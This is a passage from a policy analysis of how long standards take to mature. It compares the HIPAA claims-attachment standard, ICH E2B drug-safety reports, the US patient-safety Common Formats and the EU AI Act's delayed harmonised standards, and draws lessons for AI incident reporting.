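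Some organisations did not wait for an official standard. At least one of the contractors that process claims for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, has exchanged HL7 documents inside X12 messages for more than 15 years. Insurers that handle workplace injuries also commonly use the standards. But HHS found that the lack of an official standard had deterred most of the industry from investing. The 1996 law may have contributed, because a company that built its own system risked having to replace it once HHS chose a standard.

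HHS estimates that the rule will cost $478 million a year and save $782 million, averaged over 20 years with later amounts discounted at 7%. That is a net saving of about $304 million a year, although the rule's summary mistakenly calls it a net cost. A fact sheet of the same title from CMS (2026), the HHS agency that runs Medicare, gives only the gross saving.

Both estimates are weak. HHS could find no figures for the investment the industry would need, so it adapted its 2009 estimates for upgrading the other transaction standards. For the savings, it cites a CAQH estimate that hospitals and doctors could save $328 million a year by fully automating attachments, but then assumes they would save up to $650 million. That is more than the $590 million that CAQH estimates the entire medical industry spends on staff time for attachments. On a rough calculation, using $328 million instead would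 remove most of the net saving. The rule might still be worthwhile, since HHS left out savings such as postage, but HHS's figures are not good evidence of what 30 years of delay cost.

### What the 2026 rule adopts and leaves out

The law will require C-CDA, a guide to document contents, which is the set of templates that the SMART researchers examined in 2014. The guide's title still includes the words "Draft Standard for Trial Use". The adopted release dates from 2015, with corrections from 2019. The 2014 guide to electronic signatures also has trial-use status.

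The label makes C-CDA sound less established than it is. Certified record systems already produce C-CDA documents, and nearly four in five office-based doctors had one of these systems by 2021. The more serious limitation is that C-CDA standardises little of the content. Commenters pointed out that the attachment guide recognises about 106 types of document, but C-CDA has templates for only 13 of them, and the federal certification programme tests only three.

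For everything else, a provider can send an unstructured document, such as a scanned page with a coded header. The insurer's software can use the header to identify whose document it is and where to file it, but a person still has to read the page. Allowing unstructured documents made the standard easier to finish and will probably make it easier to use. However, most attachments will be of this kind, and insurers will not be able to compare their contents automatically.

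The standard is also becoming outdated before anyone has to use it. X12 has published a newer version of its messages, and commenters said that HL7 planned to stop updating C-CDA in favour of FHIR. HHS replied that its advisers had not recommended the newer X12 version and that HL7 must maintain any guide the government adopts. HHS also declined to adopt two attachment guides HL7 wrote for dentists, because they were not in the 2022 proposal and its advisers had not recommended them. Only one dental software module is certified, according to a commenter, so most dental systems cannot produce C-CDA documents.

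HHS had also intended to cover prior authorisation, because insurers often need the same kinds of document to approve a treatment in advance. It proposed X12 messages for this at almost the same time as CMS proposed that many insurers use FHIR. Commenters objected that insurers and software companies would have to build both, and that insurers had not agreed on what information a request should contain. HHS dropped this part of the proposal and is still evaluating alternatives, including FHIR.

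Even in 2028, the rule will apply only to attachments that an organisation exchanges electronically. Small practices can keep using the post, and HHS expects some to do so. HHS also assumes that most organisations will take until the third year after the deadline to get the full savings, so most might not be using the standard until about 2030.

### Why the other transactions took four years

In August 2000 HHS adopted X12 standards for claims, payments, checks on a patient's insurance and several other transactions on the same 1996 list. It upgraded them in a January 2009 rule, with a deadline of January 2012 for most organisations. HHS took more than seven times as long over attachments, under the same statute and largely with the same standards body.

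Much of the difference probably comes from what the messages contain. A claim consists mostly of names, dates, codes and amounts of money. Before HIPAA, insurers and providers already exchanged this information in many formats, often proprietary, so X12 could build on working examples. An attachment can be almost any part of a medical record. Standardising attachments meant standardising clinical documents, which HL7 was still struggling to do, and persuading providers to keep those documents electronically.

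In an AI incident report, the date, the developer and the model's version would be fixed fields, like those in a health claim. The account of what happened and the supporting logs would be more like an attachment. If AI standards follow the same pattern as health claims, regulators could have a common form many years before they have a common way to exchange the supporting evidence.

Early adoption did not guarantee use, however. The transactions that HHS standardised in 2000 included requests for prior authorisation, but commenters on the 2022 proposal said the industry had never fully implemented that standard. Insurers differ in what they ask for and how they review it, and standardising the message did not change that. Some commenters also blamed the lack of an attachment standard, because a request for approval is of limited use without the medical evidence. HHS called this plausible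 but did not think it explained everything.

### How much of the delay was neglect

HHS missed its 2014 deadline by more than 12 years, so this case may show only that one department neglected an unglamorous task. What HHS did after 2016 supports that view. Its advisers had told it that the standards were ready, yet it took almost six and a half years to propose them and more than three more to finalise the proposal. In its own account of the years before the proposal, HHS mostly describes other people asking for a standard, including CAQH, which reported in 2019 that the industry "continues to wait".

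The extra time also brought little technical improvement. HHS judged that changes to the attachment guide between 2017 and 2022 were only maintenance, and some commenters complained of "2016-based thinking". HIPAA Journal's *Proposed Rule for Certification of Compliance for Health Plans Withdrawn by HHS* reports that HHS proposed in 2014 that insurers demonstrate compliance with three of the other transaction standards, but later withdrew the plan. This may be another sign of low priority, but it is weaker evidence because an agency can have many reasons to withdraw a proposal.

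Neglect explains the earlier years less well. HHS proposed a standard in 2005, but the people who would have had to use it objected. In 2012 its advisers still thought it was too early to recommend one. The X12 version that HHS had adopted in 2009 also lacked a segment for carrying encoded clinical documents. A later version added one.

The Medicare contractor's experience is the best evidence against this technical explanation, because its system was already running by about 2011. But a single large payer can publish its own instructions and settle ambiguities as they arise, while a national standard has to work between thousands of organisations that have not agreed on such details. The contractor's system therefore showed that the method could work, but not that the whole industry was ready for it.

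Widening the scope of the standards probably added to the delay. In 2013 the advisers recommended that attachment standards cover prior authorisation and other processes, although the 1996 law required them only for claims. The 2022 proposal included prior authorisation, which drew most of the opposition, while commenters broadly supported the part on claims. HHS eventually adopted roughly what Congress had originally required.

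The standards became ready sometime between 2013, when the advisers first recommended adopting them, and the advisers' 2016 letter. Technical immaturity can therefore explain at most 17 to 20 of the nearly 30 years between HIPAA and the final rule, and possibly fewer, since HHS took nine years to make its first proposal. The remaining 10 to 13 years were mainly administrative delay. In this case, 17 to 20 years is the fairer estimate of how long a difficult standard takes to develop, but a regulator has to wait for both kinds of delay to end before it can enforce a rule.

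## Reporting standards for drug reactions and medical errors

Two health standards serve much the same purpose as an AI incident standard would. ICH E2B is the international format for reporting that a medicine may have harmed a patient. Large drug companies have to use it, and European regulators made electronic reports compulsory eight years after the first E2B guideline. The Common Formats are voluntary US forms for reporting medical errors and other risks to patients. It took about 11 years to produce the first national statistics from them, and only a small share of the eligible organisations contributed.

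### What a drug safety report contains

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings together drug regulators and pharmaceutical companies to agree on technical requirements. It began with the EU, Japan and the United States. Its E2B guideline sets out the data elements of an individual case safety report, which describes what happened to one patient. The right-hand column below gives an invented example.

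| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | A hospital pharmacist in Spain |
| Patient | Woman, 67, with kidney disease |
| Product | Drug A, 50 mg a day by mouth, suspected; drug B, also taken |
| Reaction | Liver failure, with its start date and outcome |
| Seriousness | The patient had to go into hospital |
| Narrative | A free-text account of the case |

The sender codes the reaction using MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms, so that "liver failure" has the same code in every country. Each case also has a worldwide identification number that never changes, which helps a database recognise a case that arrives twice. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E2B (R3) on electronic transmission of individual case safety reports* (2013) says companies can also use the format to report overdoses and medication errors that led to no reaction.

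E2B largely avoided the problem that held up health claims attachments by standardising the facts that fit into fields and leaving the rest as free text. ICH let companies send supporting documents separately, or keep them and provide a list.

Companies and doctors reported drug reactions on paper forms for decades before the electronic format existed. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark set up the first national schemes in the 1960s, according to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*, and the World Health Organization started an international programme after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typed the paper reports into a database by hand, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA updates set the stage for broader use of harmonized standards*. Companies already had a duty to report when FDA's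 2014 rule on electronic reports changed how they had to file.

### From the 1997 guideline to the 2026 requirement

ICH endorsed the first E2B guideline on 17 July 1997, and FDA issued it in January 1998, according to FDA's *E2BM Data Elements For Transmission Of Individual Case Safety Reports*. In February 2001 ICH published a lightly revised version, later named R2, with a technical specification for the electronic message. Electronic reporting became compulsory in the European Economic Area in November 2005, according to Brosch's EMA training slides, *Implementing ISO ICSR/ICH E2B(R3)*.

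By then ICH was working on a third revision, R3, which it had started in 2004. It put a draft out for comment in May 2005. In 2006 it decided to stop writing its own message specifications and work with ISO, HL7 and other standards bodies. The partners wanted a format that would also suit medical devices and veterinary drugs and could connect to hospital records. ISO published the resulting standard in November 2011, and ICH agreed on its guide to using it a year later.

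AgencyIQ attributes part of the delay to the new arrangement. ICH's *Revision of Electronic Submission of Individual Case Safety Reports* (2011) also acknowledges that the arrangement affected the timeline. ICH had used the comments on its 2005 draft to write the requirements it gave the standards bodies, so it already knew much of what it wanted. Building, testing and voting on the new message probably took most of the next seven years.

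The partners based that message on HL7 Version 3, and ISO published the message three months after Grieve declared Version 3 a failure. R3 still spread because regulators could require companies to use it, as with the national programmes that adopted Version 3.

Regulators then took longer to require R3 than ICH and its partners had taken to write it. EMA's *Mandatory use of international standard for the reporting of side effects* announced that the agency's management board had decided in December 2019 to make the format compulsory from 30 June 2022. FDA began accepting R3 reports on marketed drugs on 16 January 2024 and gave companies about two years to switch. It later added six months, so the US requirement took effect on 1 October 2026, almost 14 years after ICH agreed on R3 and 29 years after the first guideline.

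*Reporting premarket and postmarket safety reports to FDA using ICH E2B(R3) standards* (De, Pei and Lee, 2023) explains some of the US delay. FDA had planned to use R2 for reports from clinical trials. It then decided, partly on the industry's advice, to introduce R3 for trials and marketed drugs at the same time. FDA therefore had to rewrite and clear its guidance, update its technical specifications and wait for software vendors.

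R2's success probably also slowed its replacement, much as HL7's Version 2 slowed the switch to its successors. Companies had invested in R2 systems, and regulators had built their databases around it. An early standard can let organisations start sending reports years sooner, but they then have less reason to move to a better one.

FDA also made an exception for companies that lack the software to send E2B messages. They can type each report into a web form, the Safety Reporting Portal, which feeds the same database. AgencyIQ notes that users must enter cases one at a time, so the form suits companies with few reports. FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026) applies the R3 requirement only to direct transmissions between databases. De and colleagues write that FDA updated the form to fit R3, so its users did not have to do that work themselves.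 AI regulators could use a similar form while they wait for a standard.

### What the third revision changed

The most useful change is that R3 has the sender judge the seriousness of each event separately, whereas R2 had the sender mark the whole case as serious. Suppose a patient develops a mild rash and liver failure while taking a drug. Under R2, an analyst searching for serious cases involving a rash would find this case, even though the rash was mild. Under R3, the sender marks only the liver failure as serious. R3 also records the country where each event happened and whether a health professional confirmed it, details that R2 recorded only for the whole case.

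Nobody can fully recover this detail from older records. If an R2 report lists three events but marks seriousness only once, the analyst has to read the narrative to work out which event the mark refers to, and the narrative may not make this clear. One AI failure can also cause several kinds of harm, so a regulator designing an incident form has to choose whether to record seriousness for each harm or once for the whole report.

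Other changes in R3 were smaller:

- Senders can embed documents, such as a scan or an autopsy report, in the report itself.
- The maximum length of the narrative rose from 20,000 to 100,000 characters.
- Senders can mark a report as a correction, which separates it from a report containing new information.
- A new code covers drugs that the patient never received, as in some medication errors.

Reports under R3 still differ by region. For example, FDA requires fields for race and ethnicity, and the EU has added its own fields for the device components of some medicines. ICH attributes such differences to national law, clinical practice and attitudes to privacy, and leaves them to regional guides.

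Drug names were a harder problem. Companies may sell the same medicine under different names in different countries, and an analyst who cannot match the names will miss relevant reports. ICH noticed this early in the revision and started a separate project on identifying medicines, which became another family of ISO standards. Those standards were not ready in time, so ICH designed R3 to work without them. In 2023 FDA was still telling companies to identify products by its own National Drug Code where they knew it.

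### The US Common Formats for patient safety

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, published *To Err Is Human*, which made medical error a national political issue. Congress responded in 2005 with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which provides for Patient Safety Organizations. These organizations collect reports from hospitals and other providers and look for the causes of harm. *Common Formats for Patient Safety Data Collection* (Federal Register, 2019) describes the information they handle as confidential and privileged. Privilege generally stops a patient who sues a hospital from using such a report as evidence, so staff have less to fear from writing one.

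Almost every US hospital already had some way to report adverse events, according to *Common Formats* (2009), a brochure from HHS's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). But hospitals collected the data differently, which made trends hard to follow. The Act therefore provided for common definitions and reporting formats, and AHRQ released the first ones in 2008.

A Common Formats report first classifies what happened as an incident, which reached the patient, whether or not it did harm; a near miss, which did not reach the patient; or an unsafe condition, which makes a future event more likely. AHRQ's *Dashboard Information* lists more detailed questions for six kinds of event, including falls, medication errors and pressure injuries.

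Participation is voluntary at three stages. A hospital chooses whether to send reports to a safety organisation. The organisation then chooses whether to use the Common Formats, because the Act requires standardised collection only "to the extent practical and appropriate", as AHRQ explains. It also chooses whether to pass its data on to the national database. AHRQ's *Network of Patient Safety Databases Chartbook, 2019* (2019) counts more than 80 safety organisations, some of which did not use the formats, while others used them but did not pass on their data.

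National data arrived slowly as a result. Safety organisations began submitting records in 2012, and the volume rose sharply in 2016, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *New national analysis of hospital safety events available from AHRQ*. AHRQ's *NPSD Dashboards* dates the first national dashboards to June 2019, 14 years after the Act and 20 years after *To Err Is Human*. The dashboards drew on 1.1 million records from about 15% of the safety organisations.

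The database held almost 3.8 million events by the end of 2025. AHRQ's *Generic Dashboard* warns that these events are not a representative sample and that nobody can use them to calculate how common any kind of harm is. If reports of falls double, patients may be falling more often, or more hospitals may have joined.

Confidentiality also limits how the data can be used. A privacy centre makes records non-identifiable before they enter the national database (AHRQ, *How Does the NPSD Work?*). Analysts can study how medication errors happen, but they cannot use the database to identify a dangerous hospital or one that has stopped reporting. Congress gave up this oversight to encourage candour, but most safety organisations still contributed nothing to the first dashboards.

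### Milestones for the two systems

The dates below treat R3 as a separate standard because companies had to rebuild their systems for it.

| Milestone | First E2B format | E2B(R3) | Common Formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Before July 1997 | 2004, start of the revision | 2005, Patient Safety Act |
| First usable draft | July 1997, for the list of data elements | June 2009, first version for testing | 2008 |
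| Stable version | February 2001 | November 2011 (ISO standard) or 2013 (published ICH guide) | No clear date |
| Legal requirement | November 2005 in Europe | June 2022 in Europe, October 2026 in the US | None |
| Majority use | Probably by 2005 in Europe | By 2022 in Europe | No evidence that it was reached |
| Comparable use | Partly | Partly | Not reached nationally |

The entries for majority use of E2B in Europe are inferences from the legal deadlines. EMA's *EudraVigilance*, a guide to the European database of drug reactions, confirms that the database no longer accepts R2. Some entries are "partly" because regulators can pool cases from many companies and search them by reaction, but cannot use the reports alone to compare how often two drugs cause harm. Being able to pool and search cases is still more than HL7's clinical messages or the claims attachment standard have achieved.

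Drug companies had a legal duty to report, only a few regulators received the reports, and those regulators could reject any in the wrong format. The Common Formats had none of these advantages. This suggests that a duty to report matters more than the quality of the form, although the two systems also differ in who reports and what they report.

### How much harm goes unreported

E2B standardises the reports that companies send to regulators, but many drug reactions are never reported to either, because a doctor first has to suspect the drug and then decide to report the reaction.

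The usual estimate of how many drug reactions go unreported comes from a review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies in 12 countries. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* explains that the review compared official reports with the number of reactions known or expected from closer monitoring in hospitals and general practices. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, according to *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance*. For serious reactions, the median was 95%.

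Researchers still cite the 94% figure, including in *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention* (2026). But the review covers 1969 to 2004, before Europe made electronic reports compulsory, so it provides a baseline and cannot show whether E2B improved reporting.

A more recent Canadian study tested whether a legal duty improved reporting. Canada has required hospitals to report serious adverse drug reactions since 16 December 2019. Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024), in *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, examined the records of 500 randomly selected patients at a heart and lung hospital in Quebec, 125 from each year between 2018 and 2021. Four trained reviewers read the full record of each stay and found 302 serious adverse events, including 17 deaths. They found no evidence that the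 hospital had reported any of them, before or after the law took effect.

Hospital staff did report some events after the law took effect. The hospital's internal register listed 76 reports from about 32,000 stays in the first two years. The sample from 2020 and 2021 contained about 0.65 serious events per patient. At that rate, there would have been roughly 21,000 serious events across those stays, and staff would have reported about 0.4% of them. A sample of this size would usually contain at most one such report.

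The true reporting rate for drug reactions is probably higher than that. The researchers followed the Canadian definition, which counts any undesirable medical event in a patient who has taken a drug unless someone shows it had another cause. Many of these patients were old and seriously ill, and their doctors may have had good reason to blame the disease. The study also covers only one hospital and gives no count of reports from before the law, so it cannot rule out a small improvement.

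The best evidence on medical errors in US hospitals comes from the Office of Inspector General (OIG) at HHS. Its reviewers had studied 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and identified 299 harm events. In 2023 they asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded these events, and 154 hospitals answered about 266 of them. The hospitals had missed 49% of the 266 events, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025).

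That left 94 events that hospitals had definitely recorded. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside body, and that they reported five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise rate of compliance, and the study covered Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65. But OIG started from the medical records, so it could find events that hospitals never reported.

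OIG measured whether hospitals recorded harm events, which they must do before they can report them. It did not test the Common Formats directly. Its 2012 report had found that hospitals missed 86% of harm events, so recording seems to have improved, but neither figure shows whether the Common Formats contributed.

A standard definition of harm could help hospitals capture some of the events they miss. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that staff often did not count an event as harm, or did not normally record events of that kind, because their hospital defined harm narrowly. CMS's *Survey and Cert Letter 13 19* reports OIG's earlier finding that the Common Formats were not enough by themselves, and OIG's advice to promote a list of events covering "the full range of harm". In 2025 OIG asked again for aligned definitions and a common taxonomy. AHRQ and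 CMS agreed, but OIG's tracker still lists the recommendation as unimplemented.

Better definitions would not address other causes of under-reporting. *Pharmacovigilance Insights into Ibuprofen's Neuropsychiatric Safety*, a study of European reports, lists the main reasons as lack of awareness, difficulty in reporting, a belief that the reaction is minor and fear of the consequences. A good form makes reporting easier, and legal confidentiality may reduce the fear, but neither helps a doctor who does not know about the duty to report. In a German survey cited by *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions*, only 43% of general practitioners knew they were obliged to report.

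### Exposure and cause

Even complete reporting would not show how dangerous a drug is, because individual case reports do not contain the number of people who took it. A hundred reports of liver failure indicate a much higher risk if a thousand people took the drug than if ten million did. Researchers have to estimate the number of users from other sources. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* compared reports from 2012 to 2021 with outpatient prescriptions. Prescription figures omit people who took only hospital or over-the-counter medicines, and they do not show whether or for how long patients took the drug. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can count uses much more easily, but a regulator would still have to ask for the count.

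Regulators can learn a lot from incomplete reports. They look for signals, such as a reaction reported more often with one drug than with others, and then investigate using better data. A common format helps because it lets them search many companies' reports together. EMA expected R3 to improve the quality of the data and make it easier to search and analyse, but that was a prediction made before the format became compulsory, not a measured result.

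A signal is also only a suspicion. R3 gives different assessors a standard way to record how strongly they suspect each drug of causing each reaction, but it does not settle who is right. The evidence they need is often missing. According to the ibuprofen study, European reports do not necessarily include the patient's medical history, other medicines or dose. R3 has fields for all of these, but reporters can fill them in only if they have the information.

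R3 also has a field for whether the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again. A recurrence is some of the best evidence from a single case that the drug caused the reaction, but doctors rarely have a good reason to give a patient a drug again if it may have injured them. An AI developer could often rerun a failure safely if it had kept the logs and the same version of the model.

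## The EU AI Act and its late harmonised standards

Drug regulators could make electronic E2B reports compulsory because a usable format already existed. EU legislators set the AI Act's duties and starting dates before anyone had written the standards. The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of them, and the EU had postponed the duties that depend on the standards to December 2027 and August 2028.

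The late standards concern "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. Some high-risk systems are standalone, like a program for sorting CVs, while others are part of a product that already has its own safety law, like the AI in a surgical robot. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, have their own rules and timetable.

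### How a harmonised standard works

The EU has regulated products through harmonised standards since 1985, as the European Commission explained in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For the AI Act the process has five steps:

1. Legislators write an essential requirement in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy.
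2. The Commission sends the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC a formal request for standards that cover the requirements, with a deadline.
3. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts each standard. National standards bodies collect comments and vote on the draft in a public enquiry, then normally vote again on the final text.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and the request.
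5. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity.

A company can show that it complies without following the standard, but it then has to work out how much accuracy is appropriate and persuade the authorities that it is right. The presumption of conformity starts only when the Commission cites the standard, so a standard can be on sale for months without giving a company any legal protection. Member states and the European Parliament can object even after the citation, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw it.

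The Commission's check is demanding. Among other things, a standard's wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others must be able to reproduce its tests. HL7's Version 2, with its many optional fields, would probably have failed on the wording, and so would the C-CDA templates.

### The committee's schedule

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, soon after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023 and gave the committee 23 months to produce them. In slides from 2024, CEN-CENELEC asked how to build solid standards in two years "instead of 3-5 years", and listed several that it expected to publish in 2026, well after the deadline.

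The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, confirms that the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. In June 2025 the Commission revised its request and moved the deadline to August, but the standards bodies missed that too. The August date was unrealistic, because even the draft that became the first published standard did not reach public enquiry until the end of October.

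That month the technical boards of the two bodies agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. If national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the second vote and publish it.

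Without a second vote, the committee would leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version, which it would begin preparing immediately after publication. The enquiry is outsiders' main chance to read a draft and object to it, but their objections could not change the version that companies use first. Companies would also be basing their procedures on a text that the committee was already revising.

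The quality management standard, EN 18286, shows how fast a draft could move under pressure. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). iTeh Standards' catalogue entry from that time, *prEN 18286*, forecast publication at the end of January 2027. A later iTeh entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that a formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, so the standards bodies apparently did not skip the second vote in this case. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July, nine months after the enquiry opened and six months ahead of the forecast. At the same speed, any other draft would have had to enter its enquiry by the end of March 2026 to meet the year-end target.

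Parliament's timeline instead gives October 2026 as the publication date of EN 18286. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the standard as adopted on 12 July and in force from 14 October. The October date may be when the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal, but Parliament's timeline links only to the standards bodies' catalogue. In June, iTeh's entry still listed the standard as "Not Harmonized" under the Act.

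The table shows the ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards. One document can cover several areas, so the number of standards may differ from ten. The stages come from Parliament's October timeline.

| Area | Article of the Act | What the standard has to specify | Stage in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | How a company organises its work to comply | Published (EN 18286) |
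| Risk management | 9 | How to find and reduce risks to people | Under development |
| Data governance | 10 | How to check training and test data for quality and bias | Under development |
| Logging | 12 | Which events a system records automatically | Under development |
| Transparency | 13 | What a provider tells the organisations using its system | Under development |
| Human oversight | 14 | How people can monitor, override or stop a system | Under development |
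| Accuracy | 15 | How to measure and declare performance | Under development |
| Robustness | 15 | How a system copes with errors and faults | Under development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | How a system resists attacks, such as tampering with its training data | Under development |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | How to check a system against the requirements | Under development |

A standard "under development" can be anything from an early draft to a text awaiting publication. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because standards projects are subject to confidentiality rules (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). The committee is also preparing an overview of how the standards fit together, but following it will not give a presumption of conformity (StandICT.eu, *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards*).

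EN 18286 helps a company assign responsibilities, keep documents and control changes to its systems. It is much less useful to a regulator who wants to compare two systems, because the standard for accuracy is not ready.

### Why the standards were late

The standards are late by the Commission's timetable but not by the usual pace of standards bodies. EN 18286 took 38 months from request to publication, which is near the lower end of the three to five years that the committee considered normal and less than the 44 months that ISO's limits allow for an ordinary project. Much of the delay therefore comes from how early the original deadline was. However, EN 18286 was the first to finish, and the other standards will all take longer.

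The committee also started work before the law was final. The European Commission based its 2023 request on its own proposal for the Act, as it acknowledged when it replaced the request in 2025. Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the final text appeared in July 2024. The committee then had nine months left to finish the standards using that text.

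JTC 21 had hoped to save time by adopting or adapting international standards. For quality management, the obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on managing AI within an organisation. The Commission judged it unsuitable because its purpose and concept of risk differed from the Act's. ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, but the Act is about harm to other people. The committee therefore had to write a new standard, whereas FHIR's developers could reuse much of Version 3's clinical content.

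Harmonised standards had also never before been used to show compliance with fundamental rights, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. A toy standard can specify how much force a part must withstand without coming off, but it is much harder to specify how a recruitment system should treat different groups of applicants, partly because people disagree about what fair treatment is.

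In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission reports problems with the standards' structure and scope, how detailed their technical requirements were, and how they related to each other. These are basic issues to leave unresolved so late. The review probably helped the committee, but it would have helped more a year earlier.

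### How the EU moved the dates

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied.

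The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the start of the duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these should also apply by August 2028.

In the recitals, the part of an EU law that explains its purpose, legislators gave two main reasons for the postponement. Standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements. Legislators also mentioned the lack of common specifications and other guidance, which could have stood in for standards. They listed the delayed standards first but did not rank the reasons, so we cannot tell from the recitals whether the EU would have kept the original dates if the standards had arrived on time. Some postponement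 might have been necessary anyway, since a company cannot get a certificate from an assessment body that no authority has approved.

Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started after a transition period, which would begin once harmonised standards and common specifications were in place. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, notes that the proposal also set 2 December 2027 as the latest possible start date. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, removed the link to standards and made that date the starting date.

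The change made only a limited difference, because under both versions stand-alone systems would have to comply by 2 December 2027 even if the standards were still missing. The link could only have made the duties apply sooner, if the standards had been ready early. Removing it gave companies a fixed date to plan for.

The fixed date also removed a bad incentive. Under the proposal, companies whose experts helped to finish a standard quickly could have brought their own duties forward. Now they gain from an early standard because it gives them longer to prepare. This works only if companies believe the date is final, and the EU has already moved it once.

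The schedule is still tight. If the remaining standards appear by the end of 2026, the Commission will have 11 months to assess and cite them before the stand-alone duties begin, and companies will have to adapt their systems in the same period. The amending law also adds work, because legislators want the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product safety law. Those standards should build on AI Act standards that the Commission has cited, so delays in the current work could delay them too.

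### Arguments over the postponement

Supporters of the postponement argue that companies need to know what compliance involves before the duties begin. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that standards turn legal requirements into concrete processes and workflows. Without them, a bank that uses AI to assess loan applicants might spend heavily on following its own interpretation of the Act, then have to redo the work when the standard appears. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that European banks welcomed the extra time. The worry about having to redo work also held back US investment in electronic claims attachments.

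But inspectors could have begun enforcing the duties without standards, starting with the clearest failures, such as a recruitment system that nobody had tested, and leaving borderline cases until the standards arrived. The case for delay is therefore stronger for requirements that depend on measurement, such as accuracy, than for the high-risk duties as a whole.

Some critics think the EU used the delay to avoid a harder decision. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave the EU more time. Raposo's underlying objection is that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems. On that view, better standards would not solve the problem, because the requirements would still be excessive.

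People who want stronger protection can object that the delay rewards slow drafting. Some of the committee's experts come from companies that build high-risk systems, and those companies benefit when the duties start later. No public evidence shows that any company slowed the work on purpose, and the short deadline and difficult subject are enough to explain most of the delay. But if a legislature postpones duties whenever standards are late, companies have little reason to hurry.

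The postponement will also have an effect beyond 2027, because the Act has a grace period for systems that are on the market before the duties apply. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a model, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A system launched in November 2027 can therefore qualify, although under the original dates it would have had to comply from the start. Companies update much of their AI software often, which may limit the effect, depending on how authorities interpret a significant change.

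### Transparency and the Ombudsman's decision

The standards will influence how employers, banks and public authorities may use AI, but the public knows little about who is writing them. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a count of JTC 21's members. It found that 78 of the 143 members (55%) represented companies or consultancies, and 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025).

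The Commission, by contrast, cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The surveys may disagree partly because of their categories, since a self-employed consultant could count as an independent in one and as a consultant in the other. Neither figure is easy to check, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and a code of conduct restricts participants from revealing each other's affiliations.

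The European Commission (2025) told the campaign group that it was "not responsible for the content" the standards bodies produce, and that it could only review finished standards and decide whether to endorse them. In July 2025 the group complained to the Ombudsman, relying partly on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court had stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the development of harmonised standards, and in 2024 it held that such standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them.

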